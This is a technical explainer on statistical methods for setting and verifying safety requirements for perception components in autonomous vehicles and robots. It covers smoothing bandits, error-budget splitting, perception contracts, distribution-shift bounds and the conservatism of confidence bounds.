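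### Choosing which setting to simulate next

In the pendulum experiment by Katz and colleagues, the perception system estimates the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. Its two characteristics are the standard deviations of its errors in angle and velocity. A run fails if the pendulum ever leans 45 degrees or more. The experiment uses 21 values of each characteristic, and computing the ground truth took 4.41 million runs.

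Their faster methods start with no runs and repeat two steps. They simulate one setting, then use all the results so far to choose the next. When the budget runs out, a setting enters the safe set if

P( P_fail(η) < q ) > 0.95

The outer probability describes what the runs have revealed about the setting, and the inner one is how often the system fails. (The paper writes γ for the threshold and δ for the 0.95. Elsewhere in these sections δ is the permitted error rate, so the paper's δ corresponds to 1−δ.)

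The first method uses a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings have similar failure probabilities. It gives every setting an estimated failure probability μ and a standard deviation σ, including settings it has never simulated. A setting enters the safe set if μ + 1.645σ is at most q. The method then simulates the setting that is predicted to enlarge the safe set most. On the pendulum, with q = 0.1, the safe set included most of the safe settings and no unsafe ones after 5,000 runs.

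This method's weakness is that it runs the same number of simulations at every setting it tries. Suppose a setting fails 8% of the time. With 100 runs, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.027, so the upper limit is about 0.125 and the method rejects the setting unless results from neighbouring settings lower the limit. With 5,000 runs, the limit is 0.086 and the method accepts the setting. But 5,000 runs are far more than the method needs to reject a setting that nearly always fails.

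The second method treats each setting as a slot machine with unknown odds, and looks for all the machines whose odds are good enough. This is called a threshold bandit. It simulates one run at a time, and describes each setting by a Beta distribution based on its own successes and failures. The next run goes to the setting with the highest value of

P( P_fail(η) < q ) + √( ln(2/c) / (2N) )

where N is the number of runs at that setting so far and c is a constant. The first term favours settings that look safe and the second favours settings with few runs. The method stops simulating a setting once it has approved it. It can therefore concentrate its runs where they matter, but it learns nothing about a setting from the settings next to it.

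### Borrowing results from neighbours

Katz and colleagues combine the two methods in what they call smoothing bandits. The program still simulates one run at a time, but each result also counts, with a lower weight, at nearby settings. The weight at distance d is

exp( −d² / (2ℓ²) )

where the length ℓ determines how far a result carries. A run counts as 1 at its own setting, 0.61 at distance ℓ and 0.14 at distance 2ℓ. The program adds up the weighted successes and failures at each setting and uses these totals in the Beta distribution.

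Smoothing saves many runs. Without it, a setting needs at least 28 successful runs to pass the 95% rule with a threshold of 0.1, so 500 runs could approve at most 17 settings. The program with smoothing found most of the safe set after 500 runs, about 0.01% of the number used for the ground truth. After 2,000 runs, it had wrongly approved two settings.

The saving depends on the assumption that neighbouring settings behave alike. Suppose a setting has two neighbours at distance ℓ, each with 25 successful runs. Together they contribute about 30 successes, which is enough for the program to approve the setting without simulating it. If the controller becomes unstable at exactly this setting and fails 30% of the time, the program will still approve it.

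To reduce this risk, the program learns a separate ℓ for each setting. It tries 100 values and calculates how well the smoothed totals for each value predict the results seen at the setting:

P(observed successes | ℓ) = ∫ Binomial(successes | θ, N) × Beta(θ | smoothed totals) dθ

θ is the setting's unknown success probability. Values of ℓ that predict the results well get more weight in the final estimate. On the pendulum, the program learned short lengths where the failure probability changed quickly, so it made little use of results from other settings there.

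This safeguard works only for settings that the program has simulated. If N is 0, the formula gives 1 for every ℓ, so the initial assumption about ℓ stays unchanged. Katz and colleagues warn that the 95% holds only if the probability model is accurate.

### Requirements for an aircraft camera

Their main application is the camera that detects other aircraft, which they describe by three characteristics. One is the horizontal field of view, from 30° to 100°. The other two, x₀ and y₀, define how the detection probability falls with distance r:

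P_detect(r) = y₀ (1 − r/x₀), for r between 200 and 1,000 metres

With y₀ = 1 and x₀ = 2,000 metres, for example, the system detects an aircraft 500 metres away 75% of the time. Beyond 2,000 metres, the modelled detection probability is zero. The lines chosen for two real neural networks never rose above the measured detection rates. In 200 simulated encounters, using these lines led to more near mid-air collisions than using the networks themselves, so the model was conservative.

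The grid has 3,528 settings. Establishing the ground truth took 10,000 encounters at each, about 35 million in total. The requirement was that near mid-air collisions occur in fewer than 30% of encounters. Each method ran five times and was measured on precision, the share of approved settings that were safe, and recall, the share of safe settings that it approved.

The Gaussian process with 100 runs per setting missed many safe settings near the edge. With 5,000 runs per setting it found them but was much slower. The Gaussian process also had an unfair advantage, because its length ℓ came from a search that would be impractical on a larger problem. Smoothing bandits with learned lengths were the most efficient method on both the pendulum and the aircraft, with precision above 95% and high recall.

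Both thresholds are far higher than most safety specifications allow. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the unsmoothed bandit would need about 30,000 successful runs to approve one setting, or over 100 million to approve the whole aircraft grid. Smoothing would save more runs at that limit than in the published experiments, but almost all the evidence for a setting would come from other settings.

### Confidence in one setting and in the whole set

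The 95% rule applies to each setting separately. If the program approves 100 settings, each with exactly a 95% probability of being safe, five of them will be unsafe on average. A precision of 95% is therefore consistent with the rule, but it does not mean that the whole set is safe with 95% confidence.

This matters because the team will usually want the cheapest component in the set rather than a random one. That component is likely to have the lowest detection rate or the narrowest field of view the set allows, which puts it at the edge of the set, where wrong approvals are most likely. The bandit method increases the risk because it stops as soon as a setting passes, which gives an unsafe setting repeated chances of approval.

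For confidence in the whole pendulum set, the union bound would divide the 5% error probability among all 441 settings. An unsmoothed setting would then need at least 86 successful runs instead of 28. It takes fewer runs to use the fast search only to choose a setting, and then retest that setting with a fixed number of new runs. The Clopper–Pearson limit from those runs doesn't depend on the smoothing or the search. If better perception never makes the system less safe, the result also covers every setting that is at least as good in all characteristics.

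### Dividing the permitted error

A requirement derived in this way can be wrong, and so can the later measurement showing that a detector meets it. If each has a 5% chance of error, the team can have only 90% confidence in the finished system. To have 95% confidence overall, the team has to divide the allowed 5% chance of error between the two steps.

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, work through such a division for a car that drives along a straight road and brakes for stationary objects. The expected number of collisions per kilometre is

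probability of missing an object × expected number of objects per kilometre

The first factor depends on the detector and the second on the road, so the team can estimate them from separate data. Suppose the target is at most 1 collision in 100,000 km. If tests show with confidence 1−α₁ that objects appear less than once per 100 km, and with confidence 1−α₂ that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them, the car meets the target with confidence at least 1−(α₁+α₂).

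If the two data sets are independent, the total error rate is α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂, which is hardly any lower.

A good split can save much more data. In another example, the target is one collision per million kilometres, and the team has to show that the miss rate and the number of objects per kilometre are both below 0.001. The table gives the amount of data needed for an 80% chance of showing each, if both true values are 0.0005 and the total error rate is 10%.

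| Error rate for detector and road | Detector tests | Road surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| 8% and 2% | 15,922 | 26,498 km |
| 5% and 5% | 19,439 | 19,443 km |
| 2% and 8% | 26,493 | 15,925 km |

Moving from the equal split to the first row saves 3,517 detector tests but adds 7,055 km of road survey, which is worthwhile if a detector test costs more than surveying about 2 km. Each task has an 80% chance of success, so the chance of succeeding at both is only about 64% in every row. Even so, reaching the same confidence by testing the whole car would require 2.3 million kilometres without a collision.

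A car has several chances to detect an object as it approaches, and its errors in successive images may be related in an unknown way. However they are related, the probability of missing the object in every image can't exceed the lowest miss probability of any single image, which can't exceed the average. Vaicenavicius and colleagues can therefore estimate one average miss rate from images picked at random from the stretch of road where braking still helps. Finding the lowest miss probability would require a separate estimate for each image, and each estimate would need a share of the error budget.

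They also derive a condition for proving that a car is unsafe. Here they make the favourable assumption that errors are independent, which is justified if a miss in one image never makes a miss in the next less likely. In the running example, a detector miss rate of at most 0.0001 guarantees that the car meets its threshold, and a rate above 0.01 proves that it doesn't. At a rate of 0.003, whether the car meets its threshold depends on how the errors are correlated, so more measurements of the miss rate alone can't determine it.

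The example is deliberately simple and treats unnecessary braking as harmless. *The missing link* offers a template for more realistic systems, which divides the limit on crashes caused by misperception among hazardous patterns, such as missing an oncoming car for several images while waiting to turn left. For each pattern, engineers set limits on how often the driving situation occurs, how often the perception errors occur in it, and how often those errors lead to a crash. They can divide the limit on perception errors again by conditions such as weather. Each limit that isn't divided further needs its own evidence, so the permitted error has to cover all of them.

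*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets a driver look away from the road. According to the paper, the standard ISO 21448 suggests breaking a vehicle's risk limit down into component requirements but "stays vague on how to accomplish that". The paper's own method averages over the uncertainty in each estimate, so it has no permitted error to divide.

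In one example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the pedestrian. The sensors missed 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, respectively. With a uniform prior, their average failure probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops to give the same figure.

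This is a reasonable estimate of the average risk, but it isn't a confidence bound. Dividing a 5% error rate equally among the three sensors and using Clopper–Pearson limits gives about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, roughly nine times as high. With a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the car would pass by the first calculation and fail by the second, so the specification needs to state which calculation applies.

### Limiting errors by what they do

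A requirement on a standard deviation or a miss rate also depends on how the errors are distributed. The pendulum simulations used normally distributed perception errors with a mean of zero. A real camera system could have the permitted standard deviation but make errors in the same direction for several images in a row, which might push the pendulum over.

A perception contract avoids this problem by limiting the individual errors. For each true state x, it specifies a set M(x) of acceptable perception outputs. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give two conditions, which refer to a set R of safe states in which the system is supposed to stay:

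- Conformance: in every state in R, the real perception output is in M(x).
- Correctness: from every state in R, any output in M(x) leads the controller to an action that keeps the system in R.

If both conditions hold, the system stays safe however the errors are distributed or related. The requirement derived from the system is the correctness condition's limit on how large M(x) can be.

Suppose a car must stop at least 5 metres from an obstacle, needs 20 metres to brake and takes a distance reading every 2 metres. It brakes as soon as a reading is 40 metres or less. It must start braking at least 25 metres from the obstacle, and one reading always falls between 25 and 27 metres. The contract must therefore require a reading of at most 40 metres in that stretch. An overestimate of up to 13 metres is always acceptable there, and at 60 metres the detector may miss the obstacle altogether.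 If the car needs 30 metres to brake, the critical stretch is 35 to 37 metres, and the largest overestimate that is always acceptable falls to 3 metres.

Miao and colleagues use contracts to correct perception while the car is driving. The car doesn't know its true state, so their method works backwards from each perception output to the set of states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest of those states. They learned the mapping from outputs to states from about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs, using a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of answers instead of one.

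They tested the method in the CARLA simulator on a car that had to keep its lane and its distance from the car ahead. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With the learned perception system, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather. The correction kept those nine safe and made 33 of the other 45 safe. Trips took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

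They attribute the 12 remaining failures to violations of conformance, where the true state was outside the learned set. The correction worked in all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third, although the perception system was the same. This is a small sample, but it suggests that a requirement derived for one controller may not suit another.

The theorem guarantees safety only if conformance always holds. On test data, the true state was in the learned set 91.2% of the time. If violations were independent, 50 readings in a row would all conform only about 1% of the time, so the theorem would cover almost no complete trips. Most trips were safe anyway, presumably because many violations were harmless or happened close together. The guarantee therefore still depends on the conformance rate, an estimated probability for which the paper gives no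 confidence bound.

### Thresholds inside thresholds

Some system requirements contain more than one probability. For example, a robot may have to stay, with probability at least 0.9, in places from which it can still avoid danger with probability at least 0.6. The 0.6 threshold excludes places that are too risky, even if the robot would often escape them unharmed. Engineers can write such requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements about what a random system does over time.

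*Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) presents an algorithm that finds a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that meets requirements of this kind. The policy that best avoids danger doesn't always meet them. In one of the paper's examples, both thresholds are 7/12, or about 0.58. That policy avoids danger with probability 0.75 but stays in acceptable states with probability only 0.5. Another policy stays in them with probability 0.67 and meets the requirement.

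Their algorithm calculates which combinations of probabilities the system can achieve from each state, and improves these values step by step. They prove that any policy it finds meets the requirement, and that it finds one whenever the requirement would still be achievable with every threshold raised slightly. Their proof requires this margin because the calculated values approach the best achievable ones from below. If the threshold and the best achievable probability are both 0.9, the calculated value might approach 0.9 without reaching it.

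The algorithm takes exact probabilities for the transitions between states as input, and the paper's main text doesn't discuss what happens when engineers have to estimate them. Engineers can allow for estimation error within the slack that the proof requires. They can raise the thresholds by enough to cover the error and look for a policy that meets the stricter requirement in the estimated model. Such a policy then meets the original requirement in the real system. If the original requirement can only just be met, no policy meets the stricter one.

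Every threshold needs a margin, including the inner ones. Suppose a policy takes the robot through a certain doorway in 20% of runs, and the estimated probability of avoiding danger from there is 0.61. This is above the inner threshold, so the doorway counts as acceptable, and the robot stays in acceptable places with probability 0.95. If the true probability at the doorway is 0.59, which is below the threshold, the probability of staying in acceptable places falls to 0.75. Raising the inner threshold to 0.62 would have ruled out the doorway. Raising only the outer threshold from 0.9 to 0.94 would not have helped, because the estimate of 0.95 would still have passed.

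The margin must grow with the length of the run, because errors in the transition probabilities add up over the steps, as they did for the robust controllers. If the error in each step is at most 0.001 in total variation distance, raising both thresholds by 0.02 is enough for a run of 20 steps. Halving this margin would require estimates twice as precise, and so about four times as many tests.

This calculation doesn't work for requirements without a time limit, which the logic also allows. Suppose engineers estimate that the system never fails in a certain state, but it actually fails there once in a million steps. If the system stays in that state forever, it will eventually fail. The estimated probability of safety is 1 and the true one is 0, so no margin on the thresholds could cover the error. The engineers would have to limit the length of the run or prove that the failure is impossible.

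## What happens when deployment differs from the test data?

The detector's upper limit of 0.0077 applies only to the conditions of the test. Two detectors could behave identically in daylight, while at night one misses 3 obstacles in 1,000 and the other misses all of them. If a team tests only in daylight, both detectors have the same probability of producing any given set of results, so a limit computed from those results cannot reflect the difference at night.

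To get a limit for the night, the team has to choose a radius, which is an assumption about how far conditions in use can differ from those in the test.

### A limit that more testing can't lower

To account for both sampling error and shift, the team can compute the upper confidence limit U from the test and substitute it for p in the earlier worst-case formulas. The resulting bound is ΓU if failures can become at most Γ times as likely, and U + ε for a total variation radius of ε. The confidence level stays at 95%, because both bounds hold whenever U is at least p.

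If failures may become three times as likely in deployment, the upper confidence limit on the detector's failure probability rises from 0.0077 to 0.023, well above the permitted 0.01. A total variation shift of 0.01 would instead raise it to 0.018. The table shows how these limits change with more testing if the detector keeps missing 3 obstacles in 1,000.

| Obstacles tested | No shift | Failures up to 3 times as likely | Total variation shift of 0.01 |
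|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0077 | 0.023 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 0.0041 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| 100,000 | 0.0033 | 0.0099 | 0.013 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0031 | 0.0093 | 0.013 |

With the limit on the ratio, the detector passes after about 80,000 obstacles. It never passes with the total variation shift, because 1% of encounters could be of an untested kind that the detector always misses. No amount of testing under the old conditions can therefore certify a miss rate below 0.01, even if the detector misses nothing in those tests.

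A better detector does help when the assumption bounds the ratio. With Γ = 3, the team has to show a miss rate of at most 0.0033 under test conditions, which takes 898 obstacles without a miss. Under the total variation assumption, the team can only make progress by justifying a smaller radius, for example by collecting data where the car will drive.

### Tolerating a stated gap between simulator and robot

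Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, study this problem for robots tested in simulation and then used in the real world. A rollout is one complete simulated run under a fixed policy. When each rollout either passes or fails and there is no shift between simulation and reality, they bound the failure probability with the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit. If the real failure probability can exceed the simulated one by at most ε, they add ε to that limit.

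Vincent and colleagues also calculate how much confidence remains if engineers ignore the gap. Suppose a robot fails in 0.6% of simulated runs and 0.8% of real ones. After 1,000 simulated runs, the 95% upper limit falls below the real failure rate if the simulator shows three or fewer failures, which happens in about 15% of test campaigns. After 10,000 runs, this happens in about 76% of campaigns, because the extra runs bring the limit closer to the simulated rate. They describe this as a trade-off between a bound's precision and its robustness to shift, and advise engineers to keep the precise bound and add an explicit tolerance for the gap instead of relying on a loose bound to cover it by accident.

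The method also extends to graded costs, such as the energy used in a run. Here the tolerance ε limits how much the share of runs below any given cost can drop from simulation to reality. If ε = 0.05, engineers who want a cost bound that holds for 90% of real runs need one that holds for 95% of simulated runs. At 95% confidence, this raises the minimum number of simulated runs from 29 to 59. If ε = 0.1, they would need a bound that holds for 100% of simulated runs, which no number of runs can provide. To bound the average cost, the method assumes that an extra share ε of runs incurs the highest possible cost, so engineers need to know that cost.

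The experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In one, a four-legged robot called Ant fails if its body leaves a permitted range of heights. Vincent and colleagues made deployment differ from the test data by changing the amount of randomness in the robot's starting position. They computed limits with tolerances of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, and estimated the true failure probability from 10,000 further runs. Whenever the failure probability rose by no more than the tolerance, the limit held at least as often as guaranteed.

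This confirms the mathematics, but the "real" robot was also a simulation. The tolerances are far too large for most safety specifications, because a limit that includes a tolerance of 0.05 can never be below 0.05.

A tolerance for shift doesn't correct the bias from choosing the policy with the best test results. In another experiment, Vincent and colleagues had a simulated hand turn an egg-shaped object, and chose the best of 20 plans after 30 runs of each. They wanted a limit on the chosen plan's cost that would hold at least 80% of the time. The ordinary limit fell short of that, but the limit met the target when they reduced the allowed error rate for each plan's limit from 20% to 1.1%.

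### Where the radius comes from

Vincent and colleagues suggest choosing the tolerance from past experience or from estimates of the simulated and real cost distributions, but acknowledge that this may be difficult. Long and colleagues suggest setting the shift radius from prior knowledge or extra validation data, or varying it to see how the result changes.

The measured distance between two data sets has sampling error, even though measuring it seems the most objective option. Suppose a team has 10,000 simulated runs and 200 real ones, and the two sets of costs look exactly alike. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that the distance between the underlying distributions is at most about 0.11. For pass/fail results, measuring the distance adds little. If none of the 200 real runs failed, the team can conclude from those runs alone,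 with the same confidence, that the real failure probability is at most 0.015.

Measuring the conditions is more useful, because it doesn't require anyone to know whether the detector was right. If 10% of test encounters took place in fog, and a log of 5,000 encounters from the new area shows fog in 28%, fog is at most about 2.9 times as common there, with 95% confidence. The team can then use Γ = 2.9. However, the detector may perform differently in the new area's fog, because the fog is thicker or something the log doesn't record has also changed. The log also covers only the months when it was collected, and next winter may be different.

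Variation between known sites gives another estimate. Suppose a team measures the detector's miss rate in 12 cities and finds that it is never more than twice the rate in the main test. Γ = 2 then covers every city so far. If the cities are a random sample of those where the car will drive, the chance that the next one is worse than all 12 is at most 1 in 13. With 95% confidence, no more than 22% of all such cities are worse. To reduce that figure to 5%, the team would need 59 cities, however many obstacles it tested in each. Cities are rarely a random sample, though. A company usually starts where driving is easiest, and nothing in the data from twelve sunny cities limits the miss rate in a snowy one. (The miss rates for each city also have sampling error. If the team ignores it, a lucky result in one city can hide a larger difference.)

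If no suitable data exist, the radius has to come from expert judgement. The team can make this judgement easier by first calculating the largest shift the detector could withstand. With a limit of 0.0077, the detector still meets the specification if failures become up to 1.29 times as likely, or if the failure probability rises by up to 0.0023. An expert then only has to judge whether the real shift could be larger. The 95% confidence level doesn't cover that judgement, so the safety case should state the two separately.

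### Checking an old model in a new environment

Peper and colleagues give a three-step method that uses data from the new environment to check whether a guarantee from the old one still applies.

1. They divide the possible states into tiles and build an interval Markov model from data collected in the original environment, with a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each perception estimate in each tile. The controller and the equations of motion are known, so these determine which tiles the system can move to next.
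2. A model checker finds the lowest probability, s, that a run meets the specification under any probabilities inside the intervals.
3. They collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability, c, that its perception probabilities also lie inside the intervals. They call c the conformance confidence.

The third step is a Bayesian calculation for each tile. It starts from a uniform prior over the probabilities of the possible estimates and updates that prior with the new counts. It then draws many samples from the updated distribution and records the share that lie inside the old intervals.

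In the running example, suppose the old upper limit on the detector's miss rate is 0.0077 and the team tests another 1,000 obstacles in a new city. If the detector misses 3 again, there is a 95% probability that its miss rate in that city is below the old limit. With 6 misses the probability is 65%, and with 12 it is 5%.

Peper and colleagues use two-sided intervals, so a safer environment can also fail to conform. For 3 misses in 1,000, the 95% interval is 0.0006 to 0.0087. A new city with no misses in 1,000 would get a conformance confidence of only about 54%.

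### What the nested guarantee means

The result for the new environment is a probability about a probability:

P( P(a run is safe in the new environment) ≥ s ) ≥ c

The outer probability comes from the new data and the prior. If s is 0.99 and c is 0.8, there is an 80% probability that at least 99% of runs are safe. The other 20% covers the cases in which the new probabilities lie outside the intervals. The old calculation no longer gives any limit in those cases, but the system may still be safe.

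A higher confidence level in the first step makes the intervals wider. The model checker then takes the worst case over a larger set of possibilities, which lowers s, but the intervals are more likely to contain the new environment, which raises c.

As printed, the procedure divides the permitted error among the possible estimates in each tile but not among the tiles, so the first step's confidence level applies to each tile separately. This weakens the guarantee for the original environment. It doesn't affect the guarantee for the new environment, which only requires the new probabilities to lie inside the intervals, however the team chose those intervals.

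The way Peper and colleagues combine the tiles is a more serious problem. They report the median of the conformance confidences, because tiles with little new data have very low values that would dominate a minimum. But the theorem requires the new probabilities to lie inside the intervals in every tile at once, and they say that it applies to their most conservative method, not to the median. Even the minimum is too high, because the method updates each tile separately, so the probability that all of them conform is the product of their values. If a model has 100 tiles with a median of 0.78, at least 50 of them are at 0.78 or below, and the product is at most 0.78⁵⁰, or about 4 in a million. The median can still serve as a warning signal, but it can't replace c in the guarantee.

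### Results on two simulated systems

In the first experiment, a simulated agent has to get within 2 units of a target in at most 100 steps without hitting either of two walls. It knows its own position but receives noisy estimates of the target's. Peper and colleagues divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. At a 95% confidence level, the certified probability of success was 0.69 from the far corner and 0.84 from a point much closer to the target.

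The validation step was then tested on 14 new data sets of 1,000 runs each. Four came from the original environment, where the agent succeeded essentially every time, and their median conformance confidences were between 0.65 and 0.78. In the other ten, a constant error in the estimates reduced the success rate to between 0.025 and 0.505, and all ten had a conformance confidence of zero. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore have separated the two groups.

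This was an easy test because the ten shifts were large enough to make the agent fail in about half of its runs or more. Peper and colleagues counted an environment as different only if its success rate was clearly outside the model's range, which was 0.58 to 1 in this comparison. They left out smaller shifts that they couldn't classify. A drop in success rate from 100% to 90% would be a serious concern for a safety specification, and the experiment doesn't show whether the method would detect it.

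Tile size had a strong effect on the certified probability.

| Tile width | Certified probability of success | Conformance confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 0.067 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 0.695 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 | 0.406 |

The first experiment also used tiles 0.5 wide, but the highest probability it certified was 0.84, so the two experiments must have differed in some other way. A low certified probability may result more from the tiles than from the system.

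The second experiment used Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. A neural network estimated the car's position from noisy images. The model had 1,008 tiles and about 23,000 transitions, and took about five minutes to build. The certified probability of reaching the goal within 200 steps was 0.9991 from the two starting states the paper gives. In both, the car is already high on the final slope and moving at or near top speed, so it needs only a few steps. Peper and colleagues name scalability as the main limitation, and say that checking every tile separately takes a lot of data.

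### Conformal prediction under shift

Conformal prediction sets a limit from the ranks of past scores. It requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the past scores and the next one is equally likely. With scores from 99 encounters, the next score then has a 1% chance of being the highest, so it stays at or below the highest past score with a probability of at least 99% for any distribution. If the next encounter takes place in fog and the first 99 didn't, the scores aren't exchangeable. The next score is then more likely to be the highest, and the past scores can't be used to calculate how much more likely.

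Long and colleagues compare two ways to adjust the limit. The first assumes that the new score distribution lies within an ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius η around the distribution of past scores, meaning that no part of the distribution moves by more than η. The adjusted limit is the ordinary conformal limit plus η. This works because each new score can be paired with an old one that is at most η lower. If the old score was within the ordinary limit, the new one is within the adjusted limit.

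The confidence level also stays the same under shift. The fifth-highest of 1,000 past scores covers 99% of future scores with 95% confidence when the distribution doesn't change. If that score is 0.62 and η is 0.1, the limit under shift is 0.72. The version that also uses a Wasserstein ball for sampling error adds two radii to the observed quantile, one for the finite sample and one for the shift. More data reduce only the radius for sampling error.

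The second adjustment uses the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which also lets a share ρ of the probability move anywhere. The team then has to cover 99% plus ρ of the old distribution before adding η. This means using the second-highest of the 1,000 scores when ρ = 0.005 and the highest when ρ = 0.007. With ρ = 0.01, no finite limit works, for the same reason that a total variation shift of 0.01 made the detector impossible to certify.

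Some methods don't need a radius because they assume engineers know exactly how much more or less common each condition is in deployment than in the test data. These methods weight the past scores by those ratios, much as in importance sampling.

### Many mixes of conditions instead of one radius

A single radius around the test distribution treats all changes of the same size alike, including changes that could never happen. If a team can bound the failure probability separately in each condition, the largest of those bounds holds for any mix of the conditions.

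In *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to systems with many continuous inputs, which engineers can't divide into a few conditions. They seek guarantees that hold over a large family of input distributions. They train several neural networks to predict how the system behaves and measure uncertainty by the spread of the predictions, which replaces the global radius and can vary between inputs. But networks trained on similar data can agree on a wrong prediction, especially far from that data, so the spread isn't automatically a valid bound.

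Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the conditions of use into situations, such as the eight combinations of two levels each of rain, wind and daylight. They keep a separate estimate of the component's failure probability in each situation and update it with field data. Some of the data can come from shadow mode, in which the component runs in a real vehicle without influencing it.

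Subjective logic represents each estimate with separate values for belief and uncertainty. After r failures in n trials, the belief in failure is r/(n+2) and the uncertainty is 2/(n+2). A situation with 2 failures in 100 trials has an uncertainty of about 0.02, while one with no trials has an uncertainty of 1. Engineers can therefore distinguish a situation where the detector does well from one where nobody has tested it, which a single pooled failure rate would not show.

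If the system can't identify its situation with certainty, it divides each result among the possible situations according to their probabilities. A miss that has a 70% probability of having happened in rain counts as 0.7 of a miss in rain and 0.3 of a miss in dry weather. For an overall figure, Herd and colleagues weight each situation's estimate by how often that situation is expected to occur, so engineers only have to change the weights when the mix of situations changes.

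These estimates aren't confidence bounds, but the same division works with Clopper–Pearson limits. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 test obstacles stood in fog, and the detector missed 2 of those and 1 of the others. If the team splits the 5% error rate equally, the limits are 0.070 in fog and 0.0062 elsewhere. With fog in 30% of encounters, the overall limit is

0.7 × 0.0062 + 0.3 × 0.070 = 0.025

This is slightly worse than the 0.023 from assuming that failures become three times as likely, because 100 obstacles are too few to give a tight limit for fog. But the team can use it to decide where to test next. Suppose a new test has 1,000 obstacles in each condition, and the detector misses 10 in fog and 1 elsewhere. The limits are then 0.018 in fog and 0.0056 elsewhere, and the overall limit at 30% fog is 0.0094. The detector passes, and it would still pass with up to about 35% fog.

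The result depends on how well the situations describe the world. Herd and colleagues assume that the failure probability is roughly constant within each situation, so fog thicker than in the test would need its own situation. Describing situations in more detail quickly reduces the test data available for each one, since ten conditions with two levels each make 1,024 situations.

The weights can also be wrong. Herd and colleagues calculate the probability of each situation by multiplying the probabilities of its conditions, as if they were independent. If 10% of encounters are in fog and 30% are at night, this gives 3% in fog at night. If fog forms only at night, the true share is 10%, so the most dangerous situation gets less than a third of the weight it should have.

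## How conservative does the specification become?

The caution built into confidence bounds and ambiguity sets can make a safe system fail its check, or keep a controller from safe actions. Engineers can measure this conservatism in four ways:

- The gap between the certified failure probability and the true one. For 3 misses in 1,000, the Clopper–Pearson limit is 0.0077. If the true miss rate is 0.003, the limit is 2.6 times too high.
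- The rejection rate, which is the chance that a component fails the test although it meets the requirement.
- The share of safe states or actions that the guarantee forbids. A car at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² stops in 25 metres. If engineers assume only 6 m/s², they have to start braking 33 metres from an obstacle, and the 8 metres in between are safe but forbidden.
- Lost performance, such as time or energy. In the experiment by Cherenson and colleagues, a larger radius made the vehicle take about a third longer to reach its goal.

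These measures can give different results. Hoeffding's limit of 0.042 is 14 times the true miss rate, but the detector would still pass almost every time if the requirement were 0.05 instead of 0.01. The gap causes rejections only when it pushes the limit above the requirement.

### How often a good detector fails the test

Suppose the detector's true miss rate is 0.003, well below the permitted 0.01, so that it misses 3 obstacles on average in a test of 1,000. It passes if the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is no more than 0.01. With the Clopper–Pearson bound it can miss up to four obstacles and still pass, with Chernoff up to three, and with empirical Bernstein none. With Hoeffding it fails even if it misses none, because the margin alone is 0.039. The number of misses varies from test to test, and the binomial distribution gives the chance that the detector passes under each bound.

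| Bound | 1,000 tests | 2,000 tests | 5,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 82% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Chernoff | 65% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 5% | 45% | 99.8% |
| Hoeffding | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 5,000 tests, the choice between the top three bounds hardly matters. The detector misses 15 obstacles on average, and it can miss up to 27 and still pass, even under empirical Bernstein. Hoeffding's margin is still 0.017 at this sample size. It falls below 0.01 only after about 15,000 tests, and the detector needs about 30,600 tests for an even chance of passing under Hoeffding's bound.

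The stricter bounds add very little safety. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 0.01 is allowed to pass at most 5% of tests. When each test uses 1,000 obstacles, it passes 2.9% of tests under Clopper–Pearson, 1.0% under Chernoff, 0.004% under empirical Bernstein and none under Hoeffding. Switching from Clopper–Pearson to empirical Bernstein therefore prevents about 3 approvals per 100 tests of this borderline detector, but causes 77 extra rejections per 100 tests of the good detector.

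Before running any tests, a team can calculate how low a detector's true miss rate must be for it to be likely to pass. To have a 95% chance of passing under Clopper–Pearson with 1,000 obstacles, the detector needs a true miss rate of about 0.0020, a fifth of the limit. With 5,000 obstacles, a rate of 0.0059 is enough.

### When margins multiply

A safety case usually contains several margins. The confidence bound raises the detector's miss rate from 0.003 to 0.0077. If the rate may double in use, the limit becomes 0.0154. With two independent looks, the certified collision rate is then up to 2.4 in 10,000 encounters, which exceeds the permitted 1. This is about 26 times the naive estimate of 0.09 in 10,000, which uses the original miss rate of 0.003.

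Neither margin is extreme. The confidence bound multiplies the miss rate by 2.6 and the allowance for shift by 2, but the second look squares their product, which raises the calculated collision rate by a factor of about 27. The car would pass with either margin alone, at 0.60 collisions in 10,000 with the confidence bound or 0.36 with the allowance for shift. An engineer who reviews the margins separately could find both reasonable and miss their combined effect.

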